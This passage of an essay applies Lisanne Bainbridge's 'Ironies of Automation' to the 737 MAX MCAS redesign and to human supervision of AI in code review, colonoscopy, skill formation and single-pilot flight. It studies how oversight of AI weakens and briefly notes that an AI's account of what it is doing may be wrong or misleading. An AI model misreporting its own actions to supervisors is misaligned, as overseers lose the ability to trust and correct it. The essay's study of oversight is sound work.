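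The decisive evidence on the MAX would come from testing crews in a simulator with the original MCAS, a false vane reading and all the resulting alarms. The crews would differ in how much they had recently flown by hand and in whether they had practised recognising the fault or only read about it. If all of them lost control about equally often, the defect would explain the crashes without Bainbridge's claims about operators. If practice at recognising the fault made a large difference but recent hand-flying did not, she would be right about diagnosis and wrong about manual skill, which is roughly what the three flights suggest.

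## What was changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. Regulators and Boeing could make another such crash less likely by taking work away from the pilots or by preparing them better for it. Bainbridge recommended both, depending on the kind of failure, so her remedies are a useful standard for judging the changes.

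### Bainbridge's remedies

Most of Bainbridge's advice is for operators who still have to watch an automatic process and take over from it. If they must notice a rare event quickly, designers should give them alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", and some analysis of those alarms. Displays should show what a value ought to be as well as what it is. If a person has to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make those decisions by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if another method would be technically better. Operators need regular hands-on control, or simulator practice instead, and training in general strategies for unforeseen faults.

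Bainbridge rejected the idea of managers deliberately making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would then stop trusting it.

Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, although a manager might expect them to need the least. Operators who deal with alarms every day get practice through their normal work, but when operators rarely have to intervene, their employer has to provide that practice separately.

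### The new MCAS

More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on reviewing Boeing's changes. They spent over 60,000 hours on the review and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests, according to the summary the FAA (2020) published when it lifted the grounding. The FAA's own flight and simulator tests took about 50 hours.

In the new software, MCAS works as follows:

1. The software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5°, MCAS cannot act. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the whole speed trim system, which includes MCAS, then switches off.
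2. If the vanes agree that the angle is high, MCAS can move the stabilizer nose-down once. It cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
3. The software stops the movement while the elevators still have enough travel left to control the aircraft's pitch.
4. A separate monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down a false trim command from either of them, including commands that have nothing to do with MCAS.

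The first step alone would have kept MCAS from moving the stabilizer on all three flights, because the angle-of-attack vanes disagreed by about 21° on the Lion Air aircraft and by 59° on the Ethiopian one.

The later steps matter if both vanes are wrong in the same way, because matching readings would pass the comparison. The crew would then face a single movement of limited size instead of a series. At the MAX's early rate of one false reading per million hours for each vane, both would fail independently on about four in every trillion two-hour flights. The real risk must be higher, because one cause can affect both vanes, much as ice probably blocked several airspeed probes at once on Air France 447.

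The third step also limits the software so that pilots can return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone, as Boeing had previously assumed they could. According to the FAA directive quoted in Aviation Today (2020), the new limit means pilots will have enough control "without the need to make electric or manual stabilizer trim inputs".

The FAA also set the broader aim that safe flight should not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a checklist after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. While reviewing the design against this aim, Boeing and the FAA found that a flight control computer could also fail in a way that was extremely unlikely but would have required a timely response from the pilots. Boeing added the monitor in the fourth step to deal with this failure.

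Bainbridge wanted automatic shutdown wherever that is easy and cheap. Pilots cannot shut down an aircraft in flight, but switching off MCAS has little effect on most flights. Without it, the column feels lighter than US rules allow when the aircraft approaches a stall or manoeuvres hard, which airliners seldom do. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's behaviour in a stall with and without MCAS. Boeing also wrote a checklist for a SPEED TRIM FAIL warning, in keeping with Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously.

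### Tasks removed and tasks made rarer

The redesign removed the most dangerous job that the accident crews had faced, but left others in place:

| Pilots' task on the accident flights | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Trim back after each false MCAS command | Gone if one vane fails as badly as on these flights. If both fail alike, there is one limited command |
| Cut power to the trim motor | Rarer. Pilots still need to do this for faults outside the flight control computers, such as a stuck trim switch |
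| Trim with the hand wheel | Rarer, but no easier |
| Recognise that a stall warning is false | Unchanged |
| Work out which airspeed and altitude to trust | Still necessary, but the AOA DISAGREE message now works on every MAX |

The Ethiopian crew could not trim the aircraft with the hand wheel. The FAA later had Boeing analyse and test the force needed to turn it, and a mock-up of the wheels showed how much force pilots could apply. Boeing used the results to show that the system met the rules at speeds up to the maximum operating speed. The tests therefore support the procedure for a crew that has kept its speed under control, but the Ethiopian pilots had already exceeded the maximum operating speed when they tried the wheel.

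The NTSB notes that the November 2018 directive told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew restored the power, but with the new software, doing so would not have reactivated MCAS.

A crew whose angle-of-attack vane breaks on take-off would still face a stick shaker and disagreeing instruments close to the ground. If Barshi and colleagues are right that the Lion Air crew's confusion began before MCAS acted, the redesign would have given the pilots time to recover from that confusion, because the stabilizer would not have been moving against them, but would not have prevented it.

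### Training for the return to service

Boeing added or revised eight checklists, including those for a runaway stabilizer, unreliable airspeed and the AOA DISAGREE message. The FAA required every US airline pilot to complete special ground and flight training before flying the MAX. A board of regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union finished assessing the training at London's Gatwick Airport on 22 September 2020. The FAA published the final requirements on 18 November and strongly recommended that other countries adopt them as a minimum.

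The simulator exercises included an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer that pilots had to correct with the hand wheel, and a false high angle-of-attack reading on take-off that made the airspeed unreliable. These exercises are much closer to what Bainbridge recommended than the earlier tablet course was.

The exercises follow Bainbridge's advice about general strategies less closely. They cover particular faults that investigators already understood, and a pilot who arrives for MAX training has a good idea of what will go wrong. The experiments on surprise found that practising under such conditions is better at teaching pilots the response to a fault than at teaching them to recognise it. The FAA's summary leaves the question of how effective pilot training is, along with airlines' maintenance practices, to other organisations.

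Congress also changed how the FAA decides what training a new airliner needs. President Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on 27 December 2020. Its training provisions, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, require the FAA to review a manufacturer's training proposals independently. Until the FAA has set the requirements, the manufacturer may not offer buyers rebates or other financial incentives tied to the amount of training. This weakens a commercial reason for designing an aircraft around a promise that pilots will need almost no new training.

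The act also changed who takes part in the evaluations. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA's boards must now include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from both American and foreign carriers. This is a sensible change from relying on test pilots, although pilots who volunteer for an evaluation still expect something to go wrong.

### Crew alerting and the MAX exemption

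Bainbridge's advice about analysing alarms took much longer to reach the rules. In 1996 an FAA human factors team reported that the many secondary warnings from a major failure could make it hard for pilots to identify the failure. After Air France 447, the BEA asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning that would help crews understand such a situation. The NTSB cited both in its 2019 report, which recommended that the FAA develop standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots their highest priorities, and then require these tools in airliners.

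Under the 2020 act, from 27 December 2022 the FAA could not certify a new airliner type unless its alerting system distinguished among warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Boeing had not obtained certificates for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. At the end of 2022, Congress exempted any aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, including the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

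The exemption meant that the aircraft whose crashes had led to the rule did not have to meet it. There was a reasonable argument for this, because pilots often fly several versions of the MAX, and a different alerting system on two of them could itself cause mistakes.

In exchange, Congress required two narrower improvements on every MAX. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes them as a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings. A computer calculates a synthetic reading from other measurements instead of taking it from a vane. Comparing two vanes can show only that they disagree, but with this third value, software can in principle identify which vane is wrong.

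The deadlines depended on when the FAA certified the MAX 10. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, with changes to the flight-control software and the crew-alerting system (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, after a test programme of nearly 1,000 flights and more than 2,000 flight hours, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have the two improvements before the FAA will issue its airworthiness certificate. Airlines must have them on their existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* confirms that the law requires Boeing to pay for the changes, which include new hardware.

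Being able to silence a false stall warning would have helped the crew of Lion Air 043, who flew with the stick shaker running for 96 minutes. But pilots must first be sure the warning is false, and on Air France 447 it was genuine. The synthetic reading may help them decide, and the switch then lets them stop the noise. Neither change ranks failures by importance, which would be closer to what Bainbridge and the NTSB had in mind.

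### The seven recommendations and assumptions about pilots

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. Congress later cited recommendations from the MAX investigations by number, and the NTSB has since urged it to do the same in other legislation. The NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* lists the seven but gives no status for them, so the actions of the FAA and Congress are the best guide to progress.

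In recommendation A-19-10, the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about how MAX pilots would respond to failures, taking account of all the alerts a failure could cause, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA did much of this in its review. Two-pilot crews flew evaluations in an engineering simulator. Boeing and the FAA chose airline pilots from different countries, with a range of experience, to take part alongside Boeing's own pilots. Boeing also had to assess false angle-of-attack readings, which it had left out of the original simulator tests.

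In A-19-11, the NTSB asked for the same exercise on every other US-certified airliner type, and in A-19-12 it asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about it. In a presentation on human factors, the FAA (2021) said it would carry out all the MAX recommendations together with the provisions of the 2020 act. But much of the act concerns new certificates, and rules for future aircraft cannot by themselves satisfy A-19-11, which also covers aircraft already in service.

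The next two recommendations address the core of Bainbridge's criticism of designers. In A-19-13, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and in A-19-14 it asked the FAA to build those methods into its regulations and guidance. In early 2023 the FAA told the Senate that it had completed a preliminary review of its human factors rules and its assumptions about pilot response, to decide what to change first. It had also proposed new requirements for system safety assessments, which it made final in August 2024.

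The 2020 act is stricter about response times. Under the U.S. Code, an applicant for a certificate must show that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The assumptions must come from test data, analysis or other technical validation, and must take account of the scientific consensus among human factors experts. This would have ruled out a figure like 3 seconds without evidence to support it. But the requirement starts only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations under another part of the act.

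The last two recommendations, A-19-15 and A-19-16, concern diagnostic tools. The alerting law partly serves their purpose by requiring new designs to help crews set priorities. But the NTSB wanted the FAA to require such tools on airliners generally, and the law covers only types whose manufacturers applied for certification after the 2020 act. Airliners stay in production for decades, so most pilots will fly without these tools for a long time.

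### Practice at flying by hand

Regulators have done least about Bainbridge's suggestion of regular hands-on control. The FAA told the Senate that a group it had convened to review pilot certification standards had made recommendations on improving manual flying skills. In November 2022 the FAA published an advisory circular on managing an aircraft's flight path, which encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. The circular is guidance, so airlines can still have pilots use autopilot for nearly all of every flight.

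The simulator experiments on 737 and Airbus pilots are a better argument for a stricter rule on hand flying than the MAX crashes are. A few hand-flown approaches a month cost an airline little compared with a simulator session. Guidance from the regulator does not remove pilots' worry about going outside the airline's limits.

### Less reliance on pilots, or better preparation?

The changes to the MAX mainly reduced reliance on the pilot. If the new software works as intended, a false reading from one angle-of-attack vane should not lead the stabilizer to cause a crash, even if the crew has never heard of MCAS. No amount of training could have given the same assurance with the old software.

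Bainbridge's reasoning favours this order. Her two conditions for relying on practised responses are frequent practice and a thorough understanding of what might fail. Airlines and Boeing met neither in 2018. They could have tried to meet both, but stopping MCAS automatically was simpler and did not depend on every airline keeping up its training.

Training remains just as important for the failures that the redesign does not prevent. At the 737 family's long-run rate of stick-shaker events around take-off, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about a 1 in 480 chance of experiencing one. Almost every pilot who faces a false stall warning near the ground will therefore be facing it for the first time, unless they have experienced one in a simulator.

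Airlines would have to keep training all their MAX pilots to prepare the few who will ever face such a warning, which is Bainbridge's final irony in practice. An airline looking for savings could easily conclude that the training is wasted, especially now that the worst consequence of a bad vane is gone. Bainbridge would have had it spend more on simulator practice for that reason, with unexpected faults in varied combinations. The return-to-service exercises were a start, but the reforms do far more to guarantee the software changes than to guarantee this kind of practice.

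## Supervising more capable automation

MCAS did one small job, and when it went wrong the pilots could feel the result through the controls. Many people now supervise automation that does much of their own work, often faster than they can and sometimes better. Bainbridge's reasoning about process operators applies to these supervisors, and research from 2025 and 2026 tests parts of it.

### Predictions from the 1983 paper

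Anyone who monitors a process needs to know what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge thought this already took special training or displays in batch processes, where variables have to follow a set course over time. She thought a computer's decisions were harder still to monitor. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if managers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for the computer's decisions. Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", because it is unclear which decision to accept when the person and the computer disagree.

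Bainbridge's conclusion assumes that checking a decision is about as hard as making it, but checking is often easier. A person can see that a delivery route misses a house even if they could never plan the route as well as a computer. Her argument is strongest when decisions are made quickly and bad ones look like good ones. It implies that as automation gets faster and better, people will check fewer of its decisions in detail and let more through because they look acceptable.

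Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If that is right, a new kind of automation should look easy to supervise at first and become harder to supervise when the original staff are replaced by people who learned the job with the automation already in place. Supervisors should also get less practice as failures become rarer, which is why she thought supervisors of the most successful systems might need the most training.

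These problems should matter less if someone can safely stop the process. Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". On her account, supervision should be harder in an aircraft than in an office where the work can wait.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

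The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Reviewing changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

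For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 later. Based on these percentages, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing in total but covered a smaller share of the code.

Approving a change without comment resembles Bainbridge's description of judging only whether a decision is acceptable. But a reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the change carefully. When people did review AI-written changes, they left slightly more comments than on other changes and took about 20% longer.

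Checking also became less thorough for a different reason than the one Bainbridge describes. Her human monitor fails because the computer makes decisions too fast for a person to follow, whereas a pull request can stay open until someone has time to review it. The company had too few reviewers, and it could have hired more or accepted slower growth. But a company that adopts AI to double its output has little reason to do either.

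Quality did not visibly suffer either. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes over the next two weeks. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Bainbridge's argument correctly predicts the shift away from detailed human checking, but it is too early to say whether that shift is doing harm.

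### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

A colonoscopy leaves less time for checking because the doctor has to spot a growth as the camera passes it. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after each centre introduced an AI tool. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age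 and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

Other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have missed more. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they were surprised to find a larger fall at centres with higher starting rates. Chance could produce this pattern, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. Data from similar centres that never adopted AI would help to separate these explanations.

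Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 2,000 examinations. Scientific American reports that the researchers think continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians less motivated and focused. A doctor used to having help may look less carefully but still be able to look carefully when it matters. The patient would be no better off, but this would be closer to Bainbridge's claim about monitoring than to skill decay.

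The loss also has to be set against a gain, because numerous trials have found that AI raises detection while it is in use, as Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* points out. Suppose AI adds *g* percentage points to the detection rate when it is on and its past use costs 6 points when it is off. If doctors use it in a share *p* of examinations, the average rate changes by

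*gp* − 6(1 − *p*)

With a gain of 6 points, a hospital comes out ahead if the AI is on more than half the time. With a gain of 3 points, the AI has to be on more than two thirds of the time. A hospital that always uses the AI therefore loses little until the system fails.

### Learning a skill with AI help

The Polish doctors learned their skill before the AI arrived, so they cannot show what happens to people who learn with it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment for the AI company Anthropic. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. One group could ask for help from a chatbot that could write the complete solution.

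Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that would arise by chance in only about 1 in 100 such experiments if AI had no effect. The AI group had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill that supervisors of AI-written code particularly need. Programmers without AI had encountered more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's view that people develop working knowledge by using it and seeing the result.

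How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal:

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
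| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may just have been more eager to learn. The experiment took about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so it measured only what people learned from one lesson, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with effects over whole careers.

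Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on practice, but employers may find it hard to enforce when AI is always available. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests a similar pattern. Participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who had asked did worse in the final round. They may have asked because they were already struggling, so the difference in the final round is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

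*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, between 2018 and 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records suggested AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this was not the case for users on the rosters of elite contests. The paper attributes the difference to the qualifying rounds, which filter out people who use AI instead of practising but not those who use it to support their practice. If so, a profession that tests its members without AI could still find competent supervisors, though perhaps fewer.

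No one has yet observed the generational loss of skill that Bainbridge feared, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives a reason, though it does not treat widespread skill erosion as proven. Data on AI use at work show how people apply skills they already have, and controlled experiments measure learning only on a small scale. Neither shows whether the next generation is becoming competent on the job. For example, at the software company that He and colleagues studied, most reviewers presumably learned to program before AI could do it for them, so the company's stable quality may depend on skills that its future reviewers will lack.

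### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. EASA concluded that equivalent safety cannot be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits.

Bainbridge's point about working storage helps explain why. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a pilot would fly alone for 2 to 2.5 hours. If something went wrong, the sleeping pilot might need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert and would then need a briefing. Bainbridge's manual operators also needed time to get a feel for the plant, but they were awake and could choose when to come in.

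*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment with airline crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. A passenger's illness gradually got worse in one scenario, and two hydraulic systems failed in the other. The resting pilot waited elsewhere in the building, came back about two minutes after the flying pilot called, and then had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this rule hard to follow. One flying pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only when both pilots worked through the decision together.

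The project tested too few crews for firm conclusions, and some of its results were reassuring. In a separate experiment on sleep and fatigue, crews did not perform measurably worse after one pilot had been woken early, although they reported difficulty working as a team again. EASA concluded that equal safety is unproven, not that the idea is dangerous. It plans to introduce more advanced cockpit technology on flights with two pilots first and gather experience there. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

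Unions want to keep the second pilot, and the International Transport Workers' Federation has joined a campaign against reduced crews (*Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). The unions have jobs to protect, but for now EASA's research supports their position.

In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The decision affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The agency's reasons included "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules, as Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. This suggests that people may not keep to the conditions on which a regulator allows less supervision, although the decision was not a judgment on new automation.

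### Endsley's ironies of AI

Mica Endsley, who ran some of the early experiments on being out of the loop, has restated Bainbridge's argument for AI. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, starts from what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She then adds five ironies:

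- AI is still not very intelligent.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it.
- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is for people to see its limits and biases and know when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it.

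The first irony now looks outdated. Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information it had and predict the next word. Less than three years later, AI was writing most of the code at the company He and colleagues studied. The other four do not depend on AI being weak and, if correct, become more important as AI improves.

Endsley's main addition is that modern AI learns from data instead of following written rules. Even its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on, and its behaviour can change as it learns. A supervisor's accurate understanding of the system may therefore become out of date.

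Endsley also casts doubt on Bainbridge's fallback, in which the monitor judges whether a decision looks acceptable. People tend to start from an AI's recommendation and then look for evidence about it, so their judgement is not independent. They are also bad at knowing when they have lost track. She cites a review of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness corresponded poorly to objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% thought the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

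Much of this evidence comes from earlier automation, and Endsley acknowledges that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI affects skills. The experiments with programmers have since provided some of the missing evidence.

In *Ironies of Agentic AI*, Reinbold (2025) restates Bainbridge's argument to cover AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. He argues that failures will often occur at the edge of what AI can do, where people are least able to help because they have been out of the loop. This is plausible for very difficult tasks, but AI can also fail at tasks that people find easy, where a supervisor without much practice might still notice the error.

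### When takeover matters less

If automation is reliable enough, it may not matter that its supervisors can't correct its failures. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and its supervisor corrects nine failures in ten. One use in 10,000 then ends badly. If a better system fails only once in 20,000 uses, half as many uses end badly even if the supervisor corrects nothing. A supervisor cannot miss more failures than occur, so the harm from lost skill is limited, and enough reliability will always outweigh it.

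It is difficult to show that the system is that reliable. If it completes *n* trials without failing, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a failure, under conditions like those in real use. They might also have to start again after a major update. Endsley recommends testing AI with its human users before each new deployment.

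An organisation could relax supervision in stages as this kind of evidence accumulates. For example, a physician might approve every acne cream prescription an AI system writes for the first 100 patients, review the next 400 after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. If the first 100 patients pass without a serious error, the rate of such errors is probably below 3%. If all 500 do, it is probably below 0.6%. That rate might be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for a flight control system. These estimates assume that the physician notices every serious error, which gets harder after hundreds of sound prescriptions.

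Another answer to Bainbridge is to have machines monitor machines. The repaired MAX already does this with its two flight control computers. If two AI reviewers each independently miss one error in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they learned from similar data and miss the same errors, the second may add almost nothing. Machines also cannot yet replace every human check. Rutten and colleagues found that sensors are less accurate than a co-pilot at detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, and that computers can cross-check only some of a pilot's predictable tasks.

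Better explanations might restore the understanding that supervisors lose. Endsley cites two large reviews that found people were more aware of the situation, and less out of the loop, when a system showed what it was doing. She also warns that nobody has time to study a detailed explanation during an emergency, and that wrong ideas about how an AI works are hard to correct. Bainbridge worried that if a computer presents information so clearly that operators don't have to think about it, they may learn little from it. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest a partial answer, because the programmers who asked for explanations and worked to understand them did well on the quiz.

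The option of stopping or undoing the work weakens Bainbridge's argument most directly. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a recent essay on her paper, recommends asking how tight the time limits are before comparing an AI task with a control room, although it concludes that quick decisions under stress will be more common than people expect. Time is not the only consideration, because people can undo a mistake only if they notice it:

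| Task | Can people pause or undo it? | Are they likely to notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing software | Usually | Yes if the program stops working, less so if the defect is subtle |
| Prescribing an acne cream | Usually, by stopping the treatment | Often, if the patient reports a problem |
| Looking for adenomas | Doctors can repeat the examination | Rarely, since a missed growth gives no sign |
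| Cruising on a long flight | No | Usually, because alarms sound |

Being able to pause an automated system is not enough to supervise it. In an AI-assisted colonoscopy, for example, the doctor can stop at any moment but has no reason to stop for a growth that neither the doctor nor the AI has seen.

### Where the MAX is a poor guide to AI

MCAS was simple software that followed rules its programmers had written. Once engineers considered a false sensor reading, they could work out from those rules exactly what MCAS would do and correct the design. Boeing could also describe the danger to pilots in a few sentences. Nobody can read a large learned system this way, so its developers may be unable to predict how it will fail or to fix one kind of failure without affecting others.

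The crashes also provide no evidence about Bainbridge's impossible task. Boeing had not given MCAS a decision that pilots made badly, and any pilot who knew the facts could have seen that its commands were wrong. The crews struggled to work out the facts while alarms sounded and the aircraft dived. A person supervising an AI with better judgement than their own may have all the facts and plenty of time and still be unable to tell whether its answer is right.

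AI systems also fail differently from MCAS, whose false commands were rare, violent and nearly the same every time. They can make many kinds of mistake, some of which look like good work. When mistakes are frequent, supervisors who find them get regular practice. This may keep programmers alert while AI still makes errors they can recognise, but the practice will disappear as those errors become rarer.

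AI may be easier to supervise than MCAS in one respect. MCAS gave pilots no sign that it was active, and the Lion Air pilots had no way to ask what it was doing. A supervisor can ask many AI systems what they are doing and why, although the answer may be wrong or misleading.

In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley compares Boeing's management with that of companies adopting AI. She says that years of cost-cutting pushed safety down the organisation, and that managers enthusiastic about technology overlooked its limits and the people who had to use it. This lesson applies to AI more safely than any lesson about Boeing's software, because a company can fail to test its assumptions about supervisors whatever kind of automation it builds.
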